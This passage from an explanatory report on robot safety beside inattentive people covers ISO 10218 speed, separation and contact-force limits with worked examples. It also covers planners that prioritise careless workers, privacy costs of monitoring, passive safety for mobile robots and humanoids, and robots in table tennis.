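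### A robot that plans around careless workers

Another approach is to estimate attention from people's past behavior. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2024), in *Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Careless Humans*, define a person's carelessness as the likelihood that they overlook a safety alarm. In their main example, a robot puts boxes on pick-up tables for four packers. The robot may approach a table only while that table's packer is outside a marked zone around it. If the packer is ready to return before the box is there, an alarm signals them to wait, but a careless packer may walk in anyway.

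The robot cannot observe this likelihood directly, and someone who has never faced an alarm has given it no evidence. So it calculates only how careless each person has been compared with the others:

βᵢ = Vᵢ / (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N)

Vᵢ is the number of times person i has ignored an alarm so far, and N is the number of people. If the four packers have ignored three, one, zero and zero alarms, their values are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Before anyone has ignored an alarm, each has a value of 0.25.

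The robot predicts from typical task times when each packer will leave the zone and when they will want to return. It then chooses the start time xᵢ of each delivery to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = θ₁ Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − eᵢ)² + θ₂ Σ exp(−βᵢ(lᵢ − xᵢ))

eᵢ is the earliest safe time to start, and lᵢ is the latest start that lets the robot finish before the packer is expected back. The first sum penalizes delay, the second penalizes finishing too late, and θ₁ and θ₂ weight the two sums. Starting two time steps late adds 0.75 × 2² = 3 to the first sum for the most careless packer, 1 for the next most careless and nothing for the other two. The robot therefore tends to serve the most careless packer first. After each delivery, it updates its predictions and plans again.

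This protects careless people by giving them fewer alarms to ignore. A packer who comes back to find the box already there doesn't have to wait and is in no danger from the delivery. The rule that the robot approaches only when a packer is in a safe place applies to everyone, however attentive they have been.

Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated runs of the packing line and 2,000 of an assembly line with two workers. Each careless worker ignored half of the alarms. The team compared the planner with one of the same kind that treated everyone as equally careless, and with a fixed rota that served people in turn.

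| Simulation | Compared with | Average safety gain | Average efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, four people | Equal treatment | 73% | 10% |
| Packing, four people | Fixed rota | 79% | 21% |
| Assembly, two people | Equal treatment | 97% | 6% |
| Assembly, two people | Fixed rota | 98% | 16% |

Washington State University's press release, *Robot planning tool accounts for human carelessness*, gives maximum gains of about 80% in safety and 38% in efficiency, but the largest gains in individual cases in the article are 100% and 36%. The 80% is close to the average safety gain over the rota on the packing line. "Safety" means fewer ignored alarms, not fewer injuries, and "efficiency" means less waiting.

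The simulations also made the robot's task easier by giving it each person's exact progress and keeping each person's carelessness constant. Real people might change their behavior in response to the planner, and a packer who worked out how it set priorities could get faster service by ignoring an alarm. The counts can also be unfair. If one packer makes the only mistake of the morning, that packer's value is 1 until someone else makes one. When a robot works with only one person, the method has nobody to prioritize. The university says tests with real robots and people are still to come.

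### Should a robot relax when someone seems attentive?

Suppose a robot has 1,000 encounters with workers, and the worker is distracted in 20% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the distracted workers and wrongly flags 10% of the attentive ones. These numbers are invented, and most detectors tested on real roads appear to perform worse.

| | Flagged as distracted | Labeled attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
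| Actually distracted | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Actually attentive | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

One policy is to relax protection when a person seems attentive, for instance by letting the arm move faster or come closer. If this saves three seconds per encounter, it saves 37 minutes over the 740 encounters. The label is right 97% of the time, and most of the 20 distracted people won't be hurt because they won't happen to step into the arm's path. Faster work also gives people less reason to disable the sensors.

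But the robot would be moving faster beside 20 distracted people. With 1,000 encounters a week, that would happen about 1,000 times a year. The mistakes also wouldn't be random. Suppose that half of the 200 distracted people are facing the robot while thinking about something else, and that the camera flags them no more often than attentive people. It then misses 90 of those 100 and 10 of the other 100, so the person is distracted in 100 of the 820 encounters it labels attentive, or 12%.

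A more basic objection is that the detector saves time only if the faster speed is unsafe beside a distracted person. Otherwise, the robot could use that speed beside everyone. But if the speed is unsafe, a distracted person whom the detector wrongly judges to be attentive could be hurt unless they notice the robot in time.

The robot can instead use the estimate only to add protection. It always keeps to limits that are safe for someone who notices nothing, and in the 260 flagged encounters it also leaves more room or waits. The 20 distracted people it misses are still protected by those limits. It also slows down unnecessarily for 80 attentive people, which adds four minutes in total at three seconds each. Even if it wrongly flagged attentive people as often as the camera that failed with 7 of 27, the total delay would be only about ten minutes.

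This policy has drawbacks too. The robot works at the cautious speed in all 1,000 encounters, and if the normal limits are good, the extra protection may prevent few injuries. The extra measure should also be one the worker can ignore. A beep, for example, would be a false alarm almost a third of the time. A designer may also be tempted to weaken the normal limits because of the detector, which would in effect bring back the first policy. One check is whether the robot would still pass its risk assessment with the detector unplugged.

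Adding protection is the better policy when a mistake could injure someone. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues' planner roughly follows this policy, using the estimate to decide whom to serve first while keeping the same safety rule for everyone. Relaxing protection is reasonable when a mistake would only be inconvenient, as when a robotic head starts talking again a little too soon.

### The privacy cost of watching workers

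To estimate attention, a system has to watch people closely, often for a whole shift. Poultney (2026), in *All new cars in the EU now require a camera*, calls the cameras in new cars a "privacy nightmare". Workers may have more to worry about, since their employer can use the data to judge them. Xiong and colleagues' system displays live video of the worker beside a workload score and category. The planner for careless workers keeps a count of the alarms each person has ignored. A manager might read that count as a disciplinary record, though someone who faces more alarms has more chances to ignore one.

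Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even without the video, the body points and other features extracted from their recordings carry some privacy risk. A company can reduce the risk by processing images inside the machine, deleting them immediately and keeping the estimates out of personnel files.

If the robot uses its estimate of attention only to add protection, the monitoring is harder to justify, because the robot is already supposed to be safe without it, so an employer should be able to show that the extra safety margin is worth the intrusion. A sensor that detects a hand near the gripper, without recording whose hand it is or where that person is looking, may provide most of the benefit. If a planner must track how many alarms each person misses, it could reset everyone's count at the end of each shift.

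## How fast and how close may a robot move beside a busy worker?

A factory robot can protect an absorbed worker by keeping to limits on speed and distance, which engineers take from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The standard describes two main ways for a robot to work by itself near people without a fence. The robot can stay far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it, or it can move so gently that a collision wouldn't injure anyone. In both cases, the permitted speed and distance follow from fairly simple physics.

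### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

In the 2025 edition of the standard, part 1 is for companies that make robots and part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install them in a workplace. Until then, most of the detail on sharing a space with people was in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the editions and finds that part 2 now contains most of that document. The formula for the robot's distance from people is now binding. The table of forces that different parts of the body can take is still only informative, but the binding text refers to it, and integrators must now measure contact forces.

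The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool, workpiece, program and surrounding machines. An arm that can safely hand over sponges becomes dangerous with a knife in its gripper. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that companies may neglect other protection if they believe a robot is safe by design.

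Part 2 covers factories and similar workplaces. ISO (2025) excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can reach, so it does not cover a robot that assists in surgery or plays chess against children. The same physics applies to these robots, but their designers have to justify the limits without this standard.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

*Speed and separation monitoring* means slowing or stopping a robot so that it is at rest before a person can reach it. The *protective separation distance*, S_p, is the smallest distance at which a moving robot can still stop before contact. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, write it as a sum:

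S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose the factory worker steps backward toward the arm without looking. The system takes a reaction time T_r to detect her and begin braking, and the arm then takes a time T_s to stop. She keeps walking at speed v_h throughout, so she covers v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot moves toward her at its full speed v_r during the reaction time, which adds v_r T_r, and then travels a stopping distance S_s while it brakes. If it slows at a constant rate, its average braking speed is half of v_r, so S_s = ½v_r T_s.

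The other terms allow for imperfect sensing. C is how far part of her body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d is the uncertainty in her measured position, and Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the distance for a robot arm that shared a table with a person placing small blocks. They assumed a robot speed of 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, 0.08 m for C and 0.02 m for each uncertainty. Because the workspace was small, they assumed a person would move toward the robot at no more than 0.8 m/s, half the usual assumption. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use 1.6 m/s, the worst-case walking speed in ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices.

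| Part of the distance | Person at 0.8 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, v_h(T_r + T_s) | 0.184 m | 0.368 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, v_r T_r | 0.024 m | 0.024 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, S_s | 0.023 m | 0.023 m |
| Reach before detection, C | 0.080 m | 0.080 m |
| Position uncertainty, Z_d + Z_r | 0.040 m | 0.040 m |
| Total, S_p | about 0.35 m | about 0.53 m |

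At walking speed, the person's own movement accounts for more than two thirds of the distance, so stopping the robot sooner helps much more than running it slowly. An extra tenth of a second of reaction time would add 19 cm, while halving the robot's speed would save only about 2 cm if the stopping time stayed the same. The camera in this experiment updated hand positions only ten times a second, so a realistic reaction time could well have been a tenth of a second longer than the one used in the calculation.

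Zhang and colleagues' robot avoided people's hands as if a spring were pushing it away, but it did not always keep even the shorter distance, 0.35 m. In trials lasting more than a minute, it was closer than that to a hand for an average of 4.6 seconds with the weakest spring setting and 0.5 seconds with the strongest. The strongest setting increased the minimum distance less for people who moved fast than for those who moved cautiously, which is a drawback if the person is in a hurry and not watching the robot.

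An integrator can also solve the sum for the robot's speed, to find how fast it may move toward someone at a given distance S. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, give the result, in which a_s is how quickly the robot can slow down and C now covers all the uncertainty in sensing:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a_s T_r)² + 2a_s(S − C)) − a_s T_r − v_h

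*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and 0.25 m for C. With those values, the robot may approach a person at 1.41 m/s from two meters away and at 0.56 m/s from one meter away. At 0.49 m it has to stand still. This suits a bystander, who can usually stay half a meter away, but a partner who takes parts from the robot's gripper would stop it every time.

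### How fast a robot may touch someone

*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps the robot slow and light enough not to injure the worker. The limits come largely from measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body to find the force and pressure at which pain began, as Zanella and colleagues recount. For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second as in a longer one, because tissue tolerates a brief knock better than a sustained push. On the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

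Engineers convert a force to a speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the share of its mass that takes part in the impact, and moves at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest. The tissue between them acts as the spring, with stiffness k.

The force is greatest when the spring is most compressed. At that moment the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, which must be m_R v/(m_R + m_H) because momentum is conserved. Together they have less kinetic energy than the robot had before it touched the person. The difference is ½μv², where μ is the *reduced mass*:

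μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

In the model, all of this missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. If F_max is the largest force allowed, ½μv² must not exceed F_max²/2k, so the highest permitted speed is:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues calculate an effective mass of 5.545 kg for a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, with nothing attached. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists values for the body, including an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter, or 75,000 N/m, for a hand. The reduced mass of the arm and hand is 5.545 × 0.6 / 6.145 = 0.54 kg, and √(0.54 × 75,000) is about 201. Dividing the 280-newton limit for brief contact by 201 gives a top speed of 1.39 m/s.

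For the chest, the effective mass is 40 kg and the stiffness is 25,000 N/m. The reduced mass is 4.87 kg and √(μk) is about 349, so the same 280 newtons allows only 0.80 m/s. Although the chest is softer than the hand, which by itself would allow a higher speed, it is heavy enough to stay where it is and absorb more of the energy instead of being knocked out of the way by the robot arm, as the hand is.

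### Heads, trapped hands and sharp tools

These speeds apply to a blunt robot hitting a body part that can move away. The next table compares them with the speeds for the same robot when the body part is trapped against something solid.

| Body part | Brief limit | Sustained limit | Top speed if free to move | Top speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 140 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
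| Chest | 280 N | 140 N | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The face is as stiff as the hand, but it tolerates less than half the sustained force and has no higher limit for brief contact. At 0.15 m/s, the arm takes almost seven seconds to move one meter, which is too slow for most jobs. If the robot cannot tell which part of a person it might hit, it has to keep to this speed everywhere. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires a specific risk assessment for contact with the head or face. The factory worker bending over a metal housing is an example of why. Slowing the arm to 0.15 m/s would protect her head, but keeping the arm out of her head's reach would usually be better.

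A trapped hand cannot move away, so its tissue absorbs all of the robot's energy. In the formula, m_H becomes infinite and μ equals m_R. Together with the lower limit for sustained force, this cuts the permitted speed for the hand by more than five sixths. For two heavier arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* gives 0.13 and 0.16 m/s when a hand is trapped. These speeds protect the hand only from the energy the robot has at contact. A motor can keep pushing afterward, as the gripper in Moscow did, so the designer has to limit the motor's force as well.

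Sharp tools concentrate force on a small area. Zanella and colleagues explain that the force limits usually assume a contact area of no more than one square centimeter, and that the permitted speed is proportional to the area. If the robot holds a screwdriver with a tip of one square millimeter, the limit for a free hand drops from 139 to about 1.4 centimeters per second. That is too slow for useful work, so the integrator has to cover the tip or keep people away from it.

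### What the formulas assume about the worker

The first formula uses the worker's distance and the fastest she might approach, and the second uses the mass, stiffness and sensitivity of her body. Neither requires her to notice or do anything, so the limits stay the same if she is facing away, wearing ear protection or distracted. Both methods therefore count as defensive behavior in the strict sense.

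Speed and separation monitoring assumes that the worker approaches no faster than v_h and that the sensor can detect her. If she lunges for a falling part at 2.5 m/s beside a robot set up for an approach speed of 1.6 m/s, she covers an extra 21 cm during the 0.23 seconds in the example above and may reach the arm while it is still moving.

Under power and force limiting, v is the speed at which the robot and the body part approach each other. If she swings her hand toward the arm at 1 m/s, the robot can move toward her hand at only 0.39 m/s before the impact exceeds the limit for a hand. If she straightens up faster than 0.15 m/s, an impact with her face can exceed the limit even when the robot is standing still. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if someone ran into it while it was stationary. Rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft covers can help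 in that case, when slowing down can't, and the 2025 edition includes all three among its measures for reducing contact risk.

Both methods also assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped, which isn't true of every robot.

### Does worst-case caution stop too much work?

In a 2025 survey of German integrators, which Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

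A robot using the standard speed limit has to move as if a factory worker might walk straight at it at 1.6 m/s at any moment, even if she spends most of the day standing still and tightening bolts. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot that repeatedly picked up and placed objects near a person whose movements they had recorded. With the standard limit, it completed 41 laps of its route in 15,000 seconds, or about one every six minutes.

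Their alternative uses a *control barrier function*, a computed limit that keeps the robot inside a set of safe states. They define a safety margin h as the smallest distance the robot predicts between itself and the person during an emergency stop, minus a required minimum of 0.25 m. The robot is in a safe state as long as h is not negative. The controller looks for the command closest to what the task needs, but accepts only commands that satisfy:

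rate of change of h ≥ −γh

γ is a constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. In one version it was 9.65 per second. With a margin of 10 cm, h may shrink by up to 97 cm per second. With 1 cm left, it may shrink by only about 10 cm per second, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The robot therefore slows gradually as it runs out of margin and doesn't have to stop whenever someone comes near.

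Parma and colleagues tried this with two controllers. One let the robot leave its planned path freely to avoid the person, and the other slowed the robot along the path and let it stray only a little.

| Controller | Laps in 15,000 seconds | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, kept near the path | 789 | 93% |

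The third controller completed 19 times as many laps as the first and still reached most of its planned points. But much of the improvement comes from relaxing the assumption that protects people who move unpredictably. The robot measures how the person is moving and assumes their acceleration will stay constant while it brakes. Those measurements give no warning when a worker who has been standing still suddenly turns around.

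This weakness appeared when Parma and colleagues tested the third controller on a real robot. At some moments the robot was still moving toward the person when the predicted distance was below the minimum, because the person's motion had changed faster than the robot could reverse. Parma and colleagues write that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. They suggest increasing the required minimum distance to allow for such errors, which would presumably lose some productivity.

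### Working faster without trusting the worker

A robot can also save time while assuming the worst about how a person will move. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, assumed that a person could move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. Before each small step, their robot calculates all the space the person could reach and all the space its own arm would pass through during that step and a full stop afterward. It takes the step only if the two spaces don't overlap, and otherwise carries out the stop it has already checked.

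They compared this with a fixed safety zone that stopped the robot whenever someone came within 0.37 m of its workspace. Twenty-eight people assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle. The pieces lay at the robot's base, so people had to keep reaching into its workspace. Fifteen worked with the new method and 13 with the fixed zone, each completing 12 trials over three days. The robot's median idle time was 36 seconds with the new method and 57 with the fixed zone, a reduction of 36%. People's own working time did not differ significantly.

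So a good part of the lost time came from the crude shape of the zone, and the robot could recover that time without relying on people to move slowly. However, the robot moved no faster than 0.43 m/s, and the participants had little to think about besides a simple puzzle. One of them reported taking pieces from the side the robot was moving away from. An absorbed worker might not do that, and although she would be just as safe, the robot might stop more often.

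Both groups felt safer after 12 trials than after one, but by the end the group with the fixed zone felt safer than the group with the new method. People may find it easier to relax beside a robot that always stops when they enter the zone.

Tonola and colleagues also keep the safety rule unchanged and alter the robot's route. Their planner estimates how long each route will take, including the time lost to slowing down for the person. Suppose a direct route takes two seconds when nobody is near, but six when the robot has to pass close to the worker. A detour that takes four seconds at full speed is then two seconds quicker. The planner keeps revising the route as the person moves. In simulations and tests with a real robot, the planner improved efficiency by up to 60% over standard approaches.

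### Safety zones based on where people go

Planners like these need access to the robot's controller, which many factories don't have. Bajrami and colleagues adjust only the size of the *protective field*, the area around a robot in which a person's presence makes it stop. Their camera records where people walk over several shifts and distinguishes those working with the robot from those passing by. Software then replays the recorded movements against several possible fields and counts how many stops each would have caused.

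The best field size balances the robot's speed against how often it has to stop. A large field lets the robot move fast because it has more room to stop, but people passing by trigger it often. Suppose a large field causes ten stops an hour and the robot loses 12 seconds each time, or 120 seconds in total. A smaller field causes two stops, which take 24 seconds, but makes the robot 2% slower, which loses another 72. The total is 96 seconds, so the smaller field is better. A still smaller field might cause no stops but slow the robot by 10%, losing six minutes an hour.

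In one factory installation, the software proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two installations tested. Bajrami and colleagues acknowledge that two installations are too few to predict the gain elsewhere.

Every field the software considers has to satisfy the separation formula with a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so the robot must be able to stop even for someone in an area that people seldom enter. A robot that ignored such areas would be most dangerous to the rare visitor. The camera never controls the robot, and a safety engineer reviews each proposal before anyone changes the field. If the camera miscounts people, the field may be inefficient, but the existing safety equipment still works.

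Even so, no companies beyond the first two agreed to try it. Bajrami and colleagues found that companies worried about data protection and did not want to repeat the risk assessment for an installation that had already passed. The researchers recommend choosing the field while planning the installation.

### Are the contact limits themselves right?

Zanella and colleagues argue that the contact limits are too strict in some situations and too lax in others. ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. The actual value depends on the robot's posture and the direction of the impact, and is often lower. For the chest, using the fixed estimate cut the average permitted speed to 57% of what the more exact calculation allowed. In some postures, though, the estimate is too low, and the robot may hit harder than the limit allows.

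Their more serious concern is trapped body parts. By their reading, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand but still calculates the impact as if the hand could move away. With the values used earlier, this gives a speed limit of 0.70 m/s, but the limit would be 0.22 m/s if the calculation assumed the hand could not move. The robot has about ten times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

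Exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily injure anyone, since pain usually begins well before injury. But the pain data come from healthy adults, so the margin between pain and injury may be smaller for someone frail. ISO/TS 15066 describes the data as limited and the values as subject to change. Zanella and colleagues add that current standards do little to address prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together, which could strain muscles and joints without a collision.

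They would like robots to detect which part of the body they might hit and whether it could become trapped. In their calculations, a robot that could touch only an arm or the torso, with no risk of trapping, could move more than ten times as fast as one always held to the limit for a trapped face. This would relax protection based on camera data, much like speeding up beside someone who seems attentive. A camera can locate a head far more reliably than it can detect attention, but mistakes would still be serious because an arm moving at the limit for a chest has about 28 times the energy it would have at the limit for a face.

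Bajrami and colleagues expect that a camera reliable enough to adjust safety limits during operation would be considerably harder to build than one that only gives advice. In the meantime, integrators can let the robot move faster by changing the layout, which requires no camera. If only workers' hands can reach the arm, moving a fixture so that the arm can't trap them against anything raises the Panda's speed limit from 0.22 to 1.39 m/s.

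## What should a robot do when stopping is not enough, as beside players?

The speed and distance limits for factory robots are based on the assumption that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. This is reasonable for a fixed arm with an empty gripper, but less so for a cart that halts in front of someone walking backward. It is wrong for a humanoid robot, which needs its motors to stay upright. Games make the problem harder because players move fast, watch the ball and may have to share half a court with the robot.

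### When it is too late to avoid a collision

In robot motion planning, a robot is in an *inevitable collision state* if it will hit something whatever it does next. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the idea, defines these states by the motion of both the robot and the obstacles around it. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h toward a large wall two meters away. Neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, and so does the region from which the robot cannot escape. A robot that slows by 2 m/s every second needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s and one meter to stop from 2 m/s.

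Ideally a robot would never enter one of these states, but it is hard to tell where they begin. LaValle writes that no practical method can determine this accurately, and that the problem gets worse with more momentum and clutter. A crowd adds people who might turn in any direction. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot avoiding every such state in a crowd would have to stop and wait too often. They let it go ahead if the estimated probability of a collision is low enough. Their estimate includes the chance that people will react to the robot, so it could be too optimistic about people who haven't noticed it.

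### Stopping in the wrong place

A more modest aim is *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest if a collision occurs. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, show that a moving robot achieves this if its distance d from the nearest person always satisfies:

d > v_r²/(2b) + V·v_r/b

This is the protective separation distance from the previous section without its allowances for reaction time and sensing. v_r is the robot's speed, b is how quickly it can slow down, and V is the fastest a person might move. For a robot moving at 1 m/s that slows at 2 m/s², and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the distance is 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 m. Mitsch and colleagues add an allowance for the time between the robot's decisions. They proved the result with a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical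 proofs, so it holds in every situation that fits their model.

But a passively safe robot is allowed to stop anywhere, even in someone's path. Mitsch and colleagues describe such a robot as free to "go kamikaze". If the factory worker is carrying a box that blocks her view, a robot cart could drive into the aisle and stop in front of her. If she then walked into it and fell, the cart would have met the standard because it was standing still.

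Their stronger standard, *passive friendly safety*, also requires the robot to leave the other party enough room to stop. It adds two terms to the distance:

V²/(2b_o) + τV

b_o is how quickly the person can slow down, and τ is how long they take to react. If the worker reacts in half a second and slows at 2 m/s², she needs another 0.64 + 0.80 = 1.44 m, which brings the total to about 2.5 m.

An absorbed person may have a long reaction time τ. If the worker takes three seconds to notice the cart, she walks 4.8 m before she begins to stop, and if she never notices it, no distance is enough. Mitsch and colleagues' guarantee against collisions holds only if the other party tries to stop on seeing the robot. If she may not see the cart, it has to stop outside her path, for instance by first pulling over to the side of the aisle.

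They also define a weaker standard for robots that cannot sense in every direction. The robot has to avoid whatever is in its field of view, and anyone approaching from outside it has to avoid the robot. This can work for vehicles in marked lanes, but it is a bad rule beside a worker who steps backward without looking, because she doesn't know she is responsible for avoiding the robot.

Where an arm stops matters too. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues point out in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that stopping is the only standardized reaction to a collision, although it can leave a person clamped. The first impact is over too quickly for the robot to reduce its force by reacting, so only a lower speed, a lighter arm or padding can help. The robot does have time to respond to the slower squeezing that may follow, which Vorndamme and colleagues say causes most real injuries and especially deaths. They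 propose that engineers test a set of reflexes in advance and that the robot pick one to suit the situation. It might hold its position, or support only its own weight so that the person can push it away. The robot would have to recognize the situation correctly, using sensors reliable enough for a safety function.

### A humanoid needs power to stand still

An ordinary industrial robot has a simple safe state. If someone cuts the power, it stops and stays still without any computation. A humanoid balances on two small feet by constantly correcting with its motors, so if it loses power while walking, it falls, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect.

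In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (August 2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". For their feasibility study, they had a Unitree G1 humanoid carry small cubes between two workstations in a 3-by-1.5-meter space. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone passing through, covered the open side. When someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller signals the robot wirelessly, and the robot's own balancing software has to stop it without letting it fall.

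Detection and messaging took about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 m in that time, nearly five times as far as in the 0.23 seconds the light arm in the previous section needed. The curtain therefore has to stand well away from the robot, and farther still if the robot might be walking toward it.

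They also interrupted the wireless connection in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot reached a stable standing position in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and didn't fall. The slowest stops took longer than the stated worst case, probably because the robot waits up to 0.19 seconds for a missing message before it treats the connection as lost. A designer should use 1.3 seconds as the worst case.

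These results are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of failure. Ding and colleagues left it to a later study to fully measure stopping distance at different speeds and how often the system stops for no reason. Timing is also harder to predict for legs than for an arm. If the message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to plant that foot somewhere suitable before it can stand still, and it may topple if it brakes too hard.

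The balancing software can fail as well. Engineers can calculate that the switches that cut power in a conventional Siemens system have about a 1.5 in a billion chance per hour of failing dangerously. No such figure exists for the humanoid's software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the complete system meets the safety level of the equipment around it.

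Until someone can make that claim, barriers have an advantage because they don't depend on the robot working properly. Humanoids lost control, thrashed and crashed into barriers during preparations for two robotics events in Beijing in August 2026, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). The reported damage was to property.

### Backing away instead of freezing

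Many robots now learn by imitating people who operate them remotely, so they also learn how those people respond when someone gets in the way. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of demonstrations in which an operator controlled two robot arms while another person worked at the same table. In one task, the robot sorts cans into bins while the person sorts bottles, and both keep reaching into the middle of the table.

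At first, the robot's operators paused the arms in place when the person came near. An AI model trained on recordings of their work often collided with the person. Song and colleagues then told the operators to pull the arms back instead, and a model trained on the new recordings learned to avoid the person.

A likely reason is that a paused arm is still in the way. A pause may also be hard to learn from, since a motionless arm looks similar whether its operator is giving way or about to continue. But Song and colleagues observed this during development and give no collision counts for it.

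Song and colleagues' main experiment compared models trained with a person at the table to models trained on recordings of the robot working alone. Each model did each task 20 times. Training with a person present led to more successes on both tasks where the robot and person worked side by side, and to fewer collisions on the one the researchers chose as a representative example. One person played the human part in every trial and picked up objects in a planned order, so the results may not carry over to someone who suddenly reaches across the table.

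Retreating also worked because the robot's own side of the table was empty. An arm that pulls back toward a different worker endangers that worker instead. A robot that learned from examples to retreat isn't guaranteed to do it every time, so it still needs limits on speed and force.

### Opponents across a table

Table tennis leaves a player almost no attention for the robot. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* that the ball can travel faster than 20 m/s and often flies for less than a quarter of a second between shots. They designed Ace, a Sony robot arm on a sliding base that beat eight of nine professional players in the spring of 2026.

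The end of the arm was designed to move at 20 m/s to match the smashes of elite players, and in tests the racket reached 22 m/s. The racket weighs about 180 g, so at 20 m/s it carries ½ × 0.18 × 20² = 36 joules, not counting the arm behind it. Under the contact formula in the previous section, a loose racket of that weight could hit someone's chest no faster than about 4 m/s.

An emergency stop would not help much once a swing had begun. If the racket slowed steadily from 20 m/s to rest in a tenth of a second, it would still travel a meter. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes how software plans each of Ace's serves, checks the plan for collisions, and then has the robot carry it out without corrections. The check cannot account for a person who steps into the racket's path afterward.

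Ace is safe to play against mainly because the table separates it from its opponent. Sony also changed the official rules so that players may not enter the opponent's side of the court or swap ends. Torrente and colleagues state that the matches posed no risk to the players. That is plausible for someone who stays behind the table, but Ace's racket can reach the net, and a player stretching for a short ball could bring a hand close to the net too. A designer who relies on the table should make sure the racket cannot reach the net while a hand is there, since a player watching the ball can't be expected to watch the net as well.

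### Teammates on the same side

No barrier separates a robot from its doubles partner. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that a humanoid and a human partner played mixed doubles at a humanoid sports event in Beijing on 22 August 2026. One partner played in front and the other behind, which keeps them apart until a ball lands between them. In the singles match that followed, a high ball and a chase from side to side made the robot lose its balance and fall flat on its back. Had the robot fallen this way in doubles, a partner at the net would have had their back to it.

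Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PingpongDuo*, worked out a more systematic way for teammates to share space. In table tennis doubles, partners must hit the ball alternately, so each one has to play a shot, get out of the way and come back in time for the next. For every incoming ball, their software chooses where each of two humanoids should stand. A risk filter, trained on simulated play, then estimates how likely it is that the robots' hands, feet or bodies will come too close. If the average of these three risks is too high, the software looks for safer positions that change the plan as little as possible, by minimizing:

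w_s × (change in striker's position)² + w_p × (change in partner's position)²

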